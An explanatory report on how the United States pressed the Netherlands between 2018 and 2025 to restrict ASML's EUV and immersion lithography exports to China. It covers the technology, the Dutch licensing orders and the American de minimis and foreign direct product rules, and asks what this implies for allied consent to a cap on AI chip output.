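# US pressure on the Netherlands over ASML's exports to China, and what it implies for allied consent to limits on chip output

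## What does ASML make, and who controls where it goes?

ASML is a Dutch company that makes the machines chip factories use to print circuits onto silicon. It leads the world market and is the only maker of the most advanced kind. On 3 June 2026 its market value closed at $668 billion, the highest any European company had reached, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML becomes Europe's most valuable company ever*. Between 2018 and 2024 the United States persuaded and pressed the Netherlands, a NATO ally, to stop ASML from selling its better machines to China. The Dutch government agreed in stages, first for the top machines and then, after a deal with Washington and Tokyo in January 2023, for the class below them. Governments seldom restrict their most valuable company's sales at another government's request, and the Dutch are no longer sure how much further they will go. In November 2026 the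 Dutch foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He was responding to the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment before Washington imposed them itself.

### Printing with light

A chip factory (a "fab") builds chips layer by layer on a bare silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, the fab deposits a film of material, coats it with a light-sensitive resist and puts the wafer into the lithography machine. The machine uses light to project the layer's pattern from a master plate, the mask, onto the resist, with optics that shrink and focus the image. The fab then develops the resist, etches away whatever the resist no longer protects, and starts on the next layer. Turning a wafer into finished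 chips takes up to six months and hundreds of steps, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025.

Export controls turn on how small a feature the machine can print. The governing relation is the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest structure the machine can print, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. k₁ reflects how much the fab has gained by tuning its optics and process. For dense lines printed in a single exposure, k₁ cannot fall below 0.25, so printing finer features beyond that limit requires a shorter wavelength or a higher numerical aperture.

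Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines use the same 193-nanometre laser light as the earlier "dry" machines, but keep a thin layer of water between lens and wafer. The water lets the aperture reach 1.35, above the limit of 1 in air. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines cut the wavelength to 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb light at that wavelength, so the machines keep the whole light path in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. With k₁ at 0.3, a demanding but workable value, the formula gives about 43 nanometres for an immersion machine and about 12 for a standard EUV machine with an aperture of 0.33. ASML's newest EUV machines, with an aperture of 0.55, reach about 7.

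*Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an early 2023 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, ranks the types of lithography as shown in the table below. The last column gives their shares of ASML's 2025 machine sales, as reported by Roy (2026) in *ASML's Systems Sales Grow in Double Digits*. Measuring and inspection tools make up the rest.

| Type | Wavelength | In commercial use since | Share of ASML's machine sales, 2025 |
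|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 13.5 nm | late 2010s | 48% |
| Immersion DUV (argon fluoride) | 193 nm | mid-2000s | 42% |
| Dry DUV (argon fluoride) | 193 nm | late 1990s | 2% |
| Dry DUV (krypton fluoride) | 248 nm | late 1980s | 4% |
| I-line (mercury lamp) | 365 nm | mid-1980s | 1% |

EUV and immersion machines, the two types at issue between Washington and The Hague, therefore bring in nine-tenths of what ASML earns from selling machines. ASML also attributed its higher machine sales in 2025 mainly to these two types, while volumes of the older types fell.

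CSIS saw little reason to restrict i-line machines because they are useless for printing advanced chips. That was fair in 2023, but the category has changed slightly since then. In 2025 ASML shipped a new i-line machine for advanced packaging, the work of joining several finished chips into one component.

### Multiple patterning

The names of chip generations, such as "16 nm" or "7 nm", are trade labels that no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip. In the 7 nm generation, the densest wires repeat roughly every 40 nanometres, so each wire and each gap is about 20 nanometres wide. An EUV machine can print that pattern in one exposure, but an immersion machine cannot, because the smallest features it can print in one exposure are about twice as wide.

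Fabs got around this limit with a technique called multiple patterning. In its simplest form, the fab splits one dense layer across two masks. It prints and etches every second line, then prints the lines in between with a second exposure. Another method needs only one exposure for the fine lines. The fab prints coarse lines, grows a thin film on both sides of each, and then removes the original lines, leaving two narrow ridges in place of each broad one. Repeating the film and removal steps doubles the number of lines again.

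The extra passes cost money because they require more masks or more rounds of deposition and etching, and each wafer takes longer to finish. Where a layer needs several exposures, the same machine also finishes fewer wafers. Errors add up too, because patterns from separate passes have to line up within a few nanometres and a misplaced edge can ruin the chip. ASML promotes EUV as needing only one exposure per layer, with fewer masks and process steps and better yield. The company has an interest in selling the more expensive machine, but it makes both kinds, and there is no doubt that EUV does better on these measures.

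Withholding EUV machines makes advanced chips more expensive for China but not impossible to make. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, yet SMIC, the most advanced Chinese maker of logic chips (the kind that process data, as opposed to memory), had reached mass production of 14 nm chips in some of its facilities by 2022, as CSIS recounts. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, had already recommended going further. In a passage that CSIS quotes, it said the United States, the Netherlands and Japan should normally refuse licences to China for both EUV and immersion machines. The commission argued that this would slow Chinese efforts to make 7 nm or 5 nm chips "at scale" and constrain production at 16 nm and below, because Chinese firms would struggle to repair or replace the equipment they had.

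Another reason immersion machines are harder to control than EUV machines is that they are general-purpose tools. DUV prints most of the layers even on an advanced chip, and an immersion machine that can help make an AI processor can also make chips for a car. Banning immersion machines therefore restricts a good deal of ordinary chipmaking, where ASML does much of its Chinese business, whereas a ban on EUV affects only the most advanced chipmaking.

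### A Dutch monopoly with American parts

ASML shipped 48 EUV and 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, which puts the company's share of the whole lithography market at about 83 percent. The market research firm TrendForce (2025) put it at about 94 percent for 2024. ASML's only established rivals are two Japanese firms, Canon and Nikon, which compete with it in DUV but make no EUV machines. Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99 percent of the market for the main types of lithography machine in 2019, according to CSIS. In early 2023 the best dry DUV machine from the leading Chinese maker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, was only a prototype, more than fifteen years behind. ASML is also the largest supplier of chipmaking equipment of any kind, with $27.5 billion of a $136.2 billion market,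 according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*.

In 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told executives at ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, that Washington believed one could be operating in China. The company denied it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, access to a machine could speed up a rival's learning about components, but it would not supply the experience of making the parts work together, the relationships with suppliers or the ability to maintain the machine.

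Those suppliers matter because ASML is largely a designer and assembler. It makes only about 15 percent of an EUV machine's parts itself, according to TrendForce. It has about 5,100 suppliers in all, and depends most on the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, the sole source of its lenses and mirrors. ASML tells investors that a prolonged failure at Zeiss would effectively end ASML's business.

The American contribution is concentrated in the light source. ASML bought Cymer, a laser company in San Diego, in 2013 to speed up the development of EUV. ASML's *Cymer* says the business still develops and builds the lasers for DUV machines, with research and manufacturing centred in that city. The San Diego site also works on EUV light, and a manager quoted in ASML's *San Diego at a glance* calls it the only place on Earth where the company creates some of its most advanced light sources. ASML has a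 second American factory in Wilton, Connecticut. The company could hardly move this work quickly, so American parts give Washington leverage over a Dutch product even though they account for a modest share of its price.

### Licences and lists

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled item. A control list describes these items by their technical properties, such as the wavelength of a lithography machine or how precisely it aligns one layer with the next. An exporter whose product fits the description applies for a licence, naming the buyer and the intended use. The authority may grant it, attach conditions or refuse. It may judge applications case by case, or follow a policy of denial, under which it normally refuses them. Controls can also cover servicing, meaning repair, spare parts, software updates and technical support for machines already delivered. Servicing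 controls matter a good deal for ASML because about 95 percent of the machines it has sold in the past thirty years are still in use.

Applications for export licences go to the Central Import and Export Office, a branch of Dutch customs that acts for the minister responsible for foreign trade. The ministry of foreign affairs sets the policy and weighs the sensitive cases. The underlying law is largely the EU Dual-Use Regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses but leaves member states to grant the licences.

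This system lets a government act without announcing anything. ASML held a Dutch licence to deliver an EUV machine to SMIC. Clarke, citing Reuters in *US lobbied hard to deny China EUV lithography*, writes that the licence expired on 30 June 2019 and that the government did not grant a new one in the eight weeks it would normally have taken to consider a renewal. The machine was not shipped, and parliament had no new law to debate. CSIS notes that in later cases, The Hague could similarly move a type of application from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without publishing the change. This discretion is very useful to an ally that wants to oblige Washington without provoking Beijing.

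But Dutch permission is not always enough. ASML reports needing licences under Dutch, American and other laws for EUV machines, specific immersion machines and some other products. A machine assembled in the Netherlands can be subject to several governments' export controls because of one international list and two American rules.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary group of 42 states that agrees by consensus on a common list of military and dual-use items to control. The list has legal force in a member state only once that state writes it into its own law, and each member decides its own licence applications. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Russia are members, but China is not.

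Under the US de minimis rule, a foreign-made item falls under US export law if the controlled American content in it exceeds a set share of its value, normally 25 percent but less for some destinations and products. No other government agreed to the 25 percent threshold, which Clarke mistakenly treats as part of Wassenaar. The controlled American content in ASML's machines was below that threshold in 2019, according to the same Reuters reporting.

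The foreign direct product rule (FDPR), also American, applies regardless of the American share of an item's value. It can bring a foreign-made item under US law because the maker used American technology or equipment to produce it or, in some versions, because it contains a component produced that way, even one that accounts for little of the price. Both rules are extraterritorial controls, since they apply American law to goods that foreign companies make abroad. An important question in this case is how far Washington used them on ASML, or only let the Dutch know that it could.

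### The output cap

An output cap would be an agreed ceiling on the number, or the total computing power, of AI chips that the world's factories may make. No such agreement exists. It would work only if nobody could equip a factory to operate outside it, and every factory that prints leading-edge chips needs EUV machines from ASML. The company makes few enough of these to count individually, though in July 2026 it planned to raise output by around 30 percent the following year, according to The Next Web's *Dutch company ASML is $300bn from a trillion*. The Dutch government decides whether the machines may leave the country. If the Netherlands stayed outside the agreement, ASML could keep supplying any factory that wanted to exceed the ceiling, unless Washington found a way to stop the shipments over Dutch objections.

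## How did Washington win the Dutch restrictions?

### One EUV machine, 2018 to 2020

The American campaign began over the EUV machine that, according to press reports, was meant for SMIC. The Dutch government had licensed the sale, worth about $150 million, in 2018. *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020), a Reuters report, reconstructs the administration's efforts to stop the sale.

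American officials first looked for a way to stop the sale themselves. The Commerce Department audited the machine and, according to one source, found too little American content to require an American licence. That left officials to persuade the Dutch government, and the two governments held at least four rounds of talks. Defence Department officials discussed the security risks with their Dutch counterparts several times, and other sources said meetings took place at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019.

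In June 2019 the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, visited the Netherlands and urged the prime minister, Mark Rutte, to block the sale. In public remarks on 3 June, Pompeo asked allies not to "do anything that would endanger our shared security interest", but did not mention chip equipment. ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June. On 18 July Rutte visited the White House, where the deputy national security adviser, Charles Kupperman, raised the sale with Dutch officials. Rutte also received a classified intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology. The usual renewal period then passed without a new licence.

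Later accounts often confuse these events. Rutte saw the intelligence report eighteen days after the licence had lapsed, so it can only have influenced the decision not to renew. The Dutch also made that decision themselves. The Commerce Department's audit had just shown that its 25 percent rule did not apply, although Lim (2024), in *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools*, attributes the EUV block to American rules imposed in 2019. The Dutch could refuse because the machine already needed a licence. As van Gerven (2023) explains in *US-Dutch ‘deal’ on export controls reeks of coercion*, the Wassenaar list covered lithography equipment of that capability.

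Alper and colleagues do not mention Washington offering anything in return. The Dutch gave up a sale in a way that committed them to very little, and in January 2020 ASML was still waiting for an answer to a fresh application. The company still expected its Chinese sales to grow that year through sales of older machines. The foreign ministry would say only that it had sovereign discretion over such licences. But *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (DutchNews.nl, 17 January 2020) reported that the ambassador had confirmed that Washington wanted to discourage exports of chip technology to China.

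On 18 December 2020 the Dutch cabinet adopted a framework for judging applications to export chip technology, and told parliament about it in confidence the same day. The trade minister described it publicly two years later in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house (*Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, 2022). Officials were to weigh each application against three aims: keeping Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as foreign weapons, avoiding unwanted strategic dependence, and preserving Dutch technological leadership and Western standards. Ministers later defended new restrictions by pointing to this framework, which predated Joe Biden's presidency.

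### From one machine to a class of machines

The Biden administration asked for much more. Bloomberg reported that the deputy commerce secretary, Don Graves, asked the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, on 1 June 2022 to ban exports of older DUV machines as well. A Dutch MP asked whether this was true. In a written answer, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*, Schreinemacher (2022) declined to discuss the conversation's contents because it was confidential, thereby acknowledging that it had taken place.

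Washington also tried indirect routes. Van Gerven, drawing on Politico's reporting, writes that the US first raised the matter in the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, although the EU has no say over national security. It then turned to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a multilateral export-control group, where the Dutch balked at signing anything that singled out China.

On 7 October 2022, before any ally had agreed to follow, the United States issued rules that in principle barred American companies from exporting highly advanced chips or chipmaking technology to China. The rules also required American citizens and residents to stop supporting advanced chip production there, whoever employed them. Schreinemacher told parliament in the letter of 1 December that these "unilateral" measures affected Dutch companies indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and staff.

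CSIS calls this a major diplomatic gamble. The United States could hurt the Chinese chip industry by itself for a while, but over several years Dutch and Japanese companies could have taken over the sales that American companies had given up (known as backfilling). The rules helped Washington in one way, because it was now asking allies to accept a loss it had already imposed on its own industry. But they also gave the Dutch a grievance, because the Americans had consulted them for two years and then gone ahead alone.

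Schreinemacher made use of that grievance. In November 2022 she said that the government would "not copy the American measures one-to-one", according to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch minister says can’t blindly follow US diktat on China chip export*. In January, two days before Rutte was due at the White House, she told a television interviewer that the October rules had changed the playing field. She rejected the idea that after two years of pressure "now we have to sign on the dotted line", adding, "And we won't." Silicon UK's *Dutch Minister Queries Compliance Over US Chinese Export Controls* (2023) adds that she called American worries about military use justified, and that she was also talking to Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and France. She wanted to be sure that other countries would also list any technology the Netherlands put on its list. She therefore objected to the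 manner of the request and the risk of acting alone, but not to the aim.

By then a deal may already have been close. On 12 December 2022 the newspaper Financieele Dagblad reported an agreement to limit chip technology exports to China. Two MPs asked the government whether the report was true and why it had not told parliament. One of them was Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, who objected to the MATCH Act as trade minister in 2026. In *Vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma (beiden D66)*, Schreinemacher and Hoekstra (2022) replied on 20 December that they could not discuss talks with partner countries, and that no change of policy was at issue at that moment. They referred the MPs to a closed briefing held twelve days earlier.

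### The understanding of 27 January 2023

Rutte met Biden at the White House on 17 January 2023. They agreed on more support for Ukraine, but on chips Rutte reported only "gradual progress", which the Washington think tank CEPA read as diplomatic language for disagreement.

Ten days later, on 27 January, Dutch and Japanese officials concluded talks in Washington. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the two allies had agreed to extend some of the October controls to their own companies. The Netherlands would stop ASML from selling China at least some immersion machines, and Japan would set similar limits on Nikon. The governments did not plan to announce the agreement, and each would need months to write it into its own law. Earlier that day, Rutte had said that if something came out of the talks, "it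 is questionable if this will be made very visible".

The White House said just as little. Durbin and Madhani (2023), in *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch*, report that its spokesman, John Kirby, confirmed the talks but would not say whether there was a deal. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had led the talks. ASML said that Sunday that it knew no details of the agreement and did not know how it would affect the company.

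The agreement's text was not published, so what each side conceded has to be inferred from later events. The Dutch appear to have won a narrower scope than Graves had reportedly sought, since the restrictions went no further than the more advanced immersion machines. A Citi analyst quoted by Fortune (2023) told investors that the agreement should ease fears of the worst case, a broad ban on DUV. The Dutch also won time, as ASML could keep delivering under existing contracts until 1 January 2024, a date the parties had agreed for that purpose, according to Techzine's *ASML scrapped shipments to China under pressure from US*. They could also write the restriction themselves, as Dutch law, without mentioning an American request.

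There is less evidence that Washington offered the Dutch something on another subject. Kirby confirmed that aid to Ukraine was on the agenda of the January talks. *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, an analysis from IEP Bocconi, a policy institute in Milan, asserts that Washington put its support for Ukraine on the negotiating table, but it gives no source. The talks covered both Ukraine and export controls, but that does not show that anyone traded one for the other.

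### A letter without China or ASML

Schreinemacher announced the planned restrictions to parliament on 8 March 2023. Her three-page letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023), does not mention China, ASML or the United States. She wrote that the cabinet had concluded, "given the technological developments", that it needed to control more chipmaking equipment, and that conversations with "international partners" had supported the same conclusion. The measures would cover what she called a "surgical" selection of very specific technologies in which the Netherlands held a unique position, such as the most advanced immersion lithography and some deposition equipment, which lays down the thin films on a wafer.

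The letter also explained why the Netherlands would act through a national list. The government preferred to add the equipment to the Wassenaar list and would submit proposals there, but Russia could block them. A ministerial order was quicker, and EU law allowed one on grounds of public security.

The same day, ASML told investors in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it would need licences for its most advanced immersion machines and did not expect a material effect on its finances.

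An MP from the right-wing party JA21 asked why the minister had left China out. Schreinemacher (2023), in *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21)*, answered that Dutch export control policy is country-neutral: officials look at the product, its uses, the end user and the destination in each case. The MP also asked whether judging licences one by one would expose each one to international horse-trading. She said it would not, because the Netherlands would judge every application nationally and on its merits. Later that year, Sullivan called the Dutch government about a few machines it had already licensed for export.

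### What the 2023 order covered

The order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), appeared in the Staatscourant, the government gazette, on 30 June 2023 and took effect on 1 September. It prohibits exporting listed equipment from the Netherlands to anywhere outside the EU without a licence from the minister. It identifies the equipment only by technical properties and sets two tests for machines that use light of 193 nanometres or longer.

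The first test, for resolution, separates immersion machines from dry ones. The machine must be able to print features of 45 nanometres or less, as calculated with the Rayleigh formula and k₁ fixed at 0.25. An immersion machine with an aperture of 1.35 meets the test at about 36 nanometres. A dry machine, with an aperture of at most 1, cannot get below about 48.

The second test separates the better immersion machines from the rest by overlay, the accuracy with which a machine aligns a new pattern with one it has already printed on the wafer. The order covers machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. Immersion machines all use the same light, so the newer models differ from older ones more in alignment than in resolution. Overlay tracks how useful a machine is for making advanced chips, and it matters most in multiple patterning.

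ASML now needed a Dutch licence to export its TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and every later immersion machine, the company said in a statement carried by Silicon Semiconductor's *Dutch Government publishes additional semiconductor export measures* (2023). Its other machines, apart from EUV, did not need one. The order also covered some deposition equipment and EUV pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off the mask. Specially designed parts for the listed equipment were included too, as were the software and technical knowledge needed to use it.

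Officials expected companies to apply for 24 licences at first and about 20 a year after that. The numbers are small because the machines are few and expensive. Schreinemacher again stressed that the measures were precise and neutral between countries in the Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023).

The Dutch had formally conceded a licence requirement, with applications decided case by case. But ASML warned its Chinese customers not to expect these machines from the start of 2024 onwards (Sterling 2024, *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*). Some reports date the Dutch controls from September 2023 and others from January 2024, because the order applied from September but the government had licensed some deliveries until the end of the year.

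### The last shipments of 2023

ASML held licences to ship three of its best immersion machines to Chinese companies before January, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Pushed Netherlands to Stop ASML China-Bound Chip Machines* (2024). Sullivan called the Dutch government about the shipments in late 2023. According to unnamed sources in The Star's *US pushes chipmaker to block sales to China* (2024), Dutch officials told the Americans to raise the matter with ASML directly. US officials then asked ASML to halt the shipments immediately, and it cancelled some of them.

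ASML gave a different account in public. In its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), issued on New Year's Day, the company said the Dutch government had recently revoked part of a licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, affecting a small number of customers in China. It mentioned recent discussions with the American government, but only about the scope of American export rules.

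Both versions can be true. The 2023 order lets the minister withdraw a licence for reasons of "national foreign and security policy", and a formal revocation would have given ASML a legal ground for failing to deliver. But it is not clear whether the revocation came before or after ASML agreed to cancel. It is also odd that the Dutch government referred Washington to ASML, because it had just written an order that gave the decision to the government.

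This was a minor concession in quantity, involving a few machines a few weeks early. It was more serious for ASML and its customers, because the January date had been part of the bargain and it turned out that the government could withdraw a licence it had already granted.

### The request to stop repairs

Washington's next request concerned machines already in China. In April 2024 the Biden administration urged the Netherlands to order companies to stop servicing sensitive equipment that Chinese firms had bought before the Dutch controls took effect, Lim reports. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, was to travel to the Netherlands with a delegation the following week. Export controls on new machines still let fabs use the ones they have. Because lithography machines need constant maintenance, a servicing ban would gradually reduce what those fabs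 could produce.

The Dutch published no such ban. Their orders of September 2024 and January 2025 contain only licence requirements. But they already had considerable control over servicing. An order in force since September 2023 required a licence for parts, software and technical knowledge for the NXT:2000i and later machines, with no exception for machines delivered before then. Schreinemacher had also told parliament in April 2023 that employees from the Netherlands would always be involved in setting up such machines and getting them to work, which required export licences. The government could therefore restrict servicing quietly, one licence at a time, without ordering ASML to abandon its customers.

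### Taking back the 1970i and 1980i

The Dutch order did not cover two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, because their overlay was not good enough. In October 2023 the United States began restricting them itself, on the grounds that they contained some American parts. ASML understood the restriction to apply to a limited number of advanced fabs. It now dealt with two licensing systems for closely related products and, according to Sterling, struggled to keep up. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what had become of the country's sovereignty.

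The two governments settled this in September 2024. The US Commerce Department updated its rules on 5 September. The next day the new Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, published an amendment in the Staatscourant, the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), which took effect on 7 September. It extended Dutch controls to immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, and its passages on lithography adopted American wording. ASML explained in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) that it would now apply to The Hague "rather than the US government" for licences to export these two models.

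In the clearest exchange of the negotiation, the Dutch accepted the American position on which machines needed control, and the Americans gave up deciding on the licences. The Dutch rule is formally wider than the American one because it applies to every buyer outside the EU. But the Dutch government judges each application separately, and it stressed in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that the measure was "not an export ban". Officials expected nine extra applications at first and then five a year.

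Klever said she had acted for security reasons, because technological advances had made exports of this equipment riskier. Her argument had some merit, since SMIC and other Chinese firms had made advanced chips with such machines through multiple patterning. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that same week that Chinese chipmakers would reach 7, 5 and eventually 3 nanometres with DUV, but with ever worse yields that would make the work uneconomic. The security risk is a reason to control the machines, but the United States already did so. It does not explain why control should move to The Hague, and ASML's description of the move as a "technical change" seems more accurate.

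### Measuring tools and upgrades

Klever's next amendment appeared on 15 January 2025 and took effect on 1 April. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) extended the licence requirement to tools that fabs use to check their work, including systems that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller and systems that measure alignment to within half a nanometre. ASML sells such inspection equipment. Van Gerven (2025), in *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list*, notes that leading-edge fabs were by then dealing with defects below 10 nanometres, so the threshold covers more than just the newest tools. The change followed an American update of December 2024.

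Two less conspicuous items directly concern lithography. One is any equipment designed to raise the number of wafers a controlled immersion machine processes per hour by 1 percent or more. A fab that cannot buy another machine can use such equipment to recover some of the time lost to multiple patterning. The other is software for optimising the patterns on DUV masks. With these items, the controls moved from restricting the sale of machines towards limiting what a Chinese fab could produce with the machines it owned, which had also been the purpose of the servicing request.

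The trade ministry spoke of a "very limited" number of technologies, and ASML again expected no additional impact on its business, according to Reuters' *Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment*. The government amended the list once more in November 2025. The table shows how control over each kind of equipment had developed by April 2025. Its dates and thresholds come from the orders, and its model numbers come from ASML's statements.

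| Equipment | Test in the Dutch order | Period | Government deciding on licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Already needed a licence before the dispute | Licence for China lapsed on 30 June 2019 | Netherlands |
| NXT:2000i and later immersion machines, including the 2050i and 2100i | Overlay of 1.50 nm or better | From 1 September 2023 | Netherlands |
| NXT:1970i and 1980i | None | October 2023 to 6 September 2024 | United States, for a limited number of advanced fabs |
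| NXT:1970i and 1980i | Overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | From 7 September 2024 | Netherlands |
| Inspection and measuring tools, throughput upgrades, DUV mask software | Various, such as finding defects of 21 nm or smaller | From 1 April 2025 | Netherlands |
| Dry DUV and i-line machines | Resolution too coarse for the list | Throughout | No Dutch licence required |

### Why everyone kept quiet

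Much of this history comes from unnamed officials, because those involved had good reasons to keep it off the record. The Dutch reasons are the easiest to see. In an April 2023 letter, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, trade minister Schreinemacher (2023) reminded parliament that trade with China had been worth 73 billion euros in 2021. She was responding to a newspaper article in which China's ambassador had warned the Dutch government about the new controls. She also said the government was discussing its "country-neutral" measures with China, among others. She could tell Beijing that the controls were not aimed at it, and tell parliament that the Netherlands had made its own assessment. A signed agreement with Washington about China would have contradicted both statements.

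The Americans wanted to keep the machines out of China and cared little about public credit. Announcing a victory would have made Rutte look as if he had given in, and might have lost him the support he needed to write the rules. By staying quiet, the administration also avoided having to explain to American equipment makers, under restrictions since October 2022, how much less the Dutch had agreed to.

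ASML's position was more mixed. It was awkward for a listed company to tell investors that it knew nothing about an agreement affecting its own products. But the months between the understanding and the order gave ASML time to discuss the details with officials, and it could present each step as a limited change in Dutch licensing. Even Beijing may have found the arrangement convenient, since it could keep buying machines that were not on the list without having to respond to a declared embargo.

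In December 2022, ministers told Dutch MPs that policy had not changed. Five weeks later, MPs read in the press that there was a deal. The ministers' answer was narrowly accurate, because an understanding does not change policy until someone writes the rule, but it left MPs unable to debate the deal before the government made it.

Unwritten terms are also easy to dispute afterwards. Baazil and Koc, who covered the negotiations for Bloomberg and spoke to more than a hundred sources, devote a chapter of *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* (2025) to a broken "gentlemen's agreement" and the anger it caused in the White House. In its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), ASML rejected the book's account and called any claim that it had knowingly broken an agreement with the Dutch, American or any other government factually incorrect. The governments never published what they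 had agreed in January 2023, so neither version can be checked against a text.

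## Could the United States have acted without Dutch consent?

In 2019 the Commerce Department could not stop the EUV machine meant for SMIC, because its audit found that the machine had too little American content to fall under US export rules. The department had set that threshold itself and could change it. In October 2023 it lowered the threshold to zero for two of ASML's older immersion models and began deciding itself whether advanced Chinese fabs could have them. In December 2024 it adopted a rule under which a single computer chip can bring a Dutch machine under American law, although it exempted shipments from the Netherlands. The United States therefore had the legal means to act alone, and in one case it did. It is much less clear that it could have kept ASML's machines out of China for long without the Dutch government's help.

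### Counting the American parts

The relevant law is the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces. *Part 734*, which defines their scope, covers every item of US origin, wherever it is. A laser built in San Diego therefore stays under American law when it reaches ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven, and also if ASML sends it on to China as a spare part. A complete machine assembled in the Netherlands is a foreign-made item, so its sale to China normally falls under the de minimis rule, which applies US controls if controlled US content makes up more than 25 percent of the machine's value.

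Suppose ASML sells an immersion machine to a Chinese fab for $60 million, and American parts account for $18 million of that. (These figures are invented.) The exporter does the calculation itself and has to keep a record of its method. It counts only the parts that would need an American licence if someone shipped them to China on their own. Say the light source, at $8 million, and $1 million of electronics meet that test, and the other $9 million of parts do not. The controlled share is then:

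$9 million / $60 million = 15 percent

That is below the threshold, so American law does not cover the machine even though 30 percent of its value is American. ASML could not reduce the share by buying lasers from its subsidiary Cymer at a discount, because the regulations require a fair market price. American technology that went only into designing or producing the machine does not count.

The controlled share can rise without any change to the machine. If the Commerce Department began to require licences to export the remaining $9 million of parts to China, the share would double to 30 percent and the machine would fall under American law. New restrictions on particular Chinese customers would not have this effect, because the calculation leaves out controls based on the buyer's identity or intended use of the item.

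With a threshold of zero, a machine is covered if it contains any controlled American parts, however little they are worth. If ASML replaced all of those parts except one $600 chip, the controlled share would be 0.001 percent, and the machine would still be covered.

An item can fall under American law without its exporter needing a licence. Part 734 determines only whether the United States claims authority over the item. Other parts of the regulations require licences for particular items, destinations and customers, and can exempt some exporters. The United States later used this distinction to claim authority over Dutch machines while leaving the licensing to the Dutch government.

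### The zero threshold of October 2023

In the autumn of 2023 the Dutch order still left out ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i. In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) set a zero threshold for American content in machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres. This threshold applied only to machines intended for developing or producing advanced chips, which for logic meant roughly the 16 nm generation or newer. Other fabs could still buy the same models without an American licence, unless the usual 25 percent threshold for American content applied.

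Van Gerven (2023) wrote in *New US export restrictions sideline Dutch government* that Washington was redefining what counts as American technology to restrict ASML's Chinese sales more than the Dutch government was prepared to. He described the rule as covering all machines with an overlay of 2.4 nanometres or better. In fact the zero threshold started exactly where the Dutch controls stopped, so it covered only the less precise machines that The Hague had left uncontrolled.

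Under an exception in the rule, the zero threshold does not apply if the country from which the machine is first exported has put it on its own control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that it had no need to add its own controls in that case. Japan had listed immersion lithography equipment for all destinations on 23 July 2023, three months before the American rule came out, so the exception covered Japanese exporters from the first day. The Netherlands did not qualify until September 2024, when it extended its own order to the two models, so the rule treated the two allies differently for most of a year.

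This is the best evidence that Washington could act without Dutch consent. The Dutch government had set its threshold at 1.50 nanometres, the United States overrode it by changing its own regulations, and ASML complied. But the change affected only what ASML called "mid critical" systems at a few advanced fabs. It does not show that ASML or the Dutch government would have accepted the same treatment for every machine, or for the repair of machines already in China.

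### From one chip to a whole machine

The Commerce Department has written about a dozen foreign direct product rules, each for a particular combination of goods and destinations or customers. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* added two for chipmaking equipment. The first applies by destination. If ASML sells an NXT:2000i from Veldhoven to a fab in Shanghai, its tests apply as follows.

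1. The machine must be on the rule's list of equipment. Lithography machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or better are on it, so the NXT:2000i qualifies.
2. The machine must have a link to American technology, and any one of three links is enough. It may be the direct product of certain American technology or software. A plant may have made it with essential equipment that is itself the product of such technology. Or it may contain a component that came from a plant of that kind.
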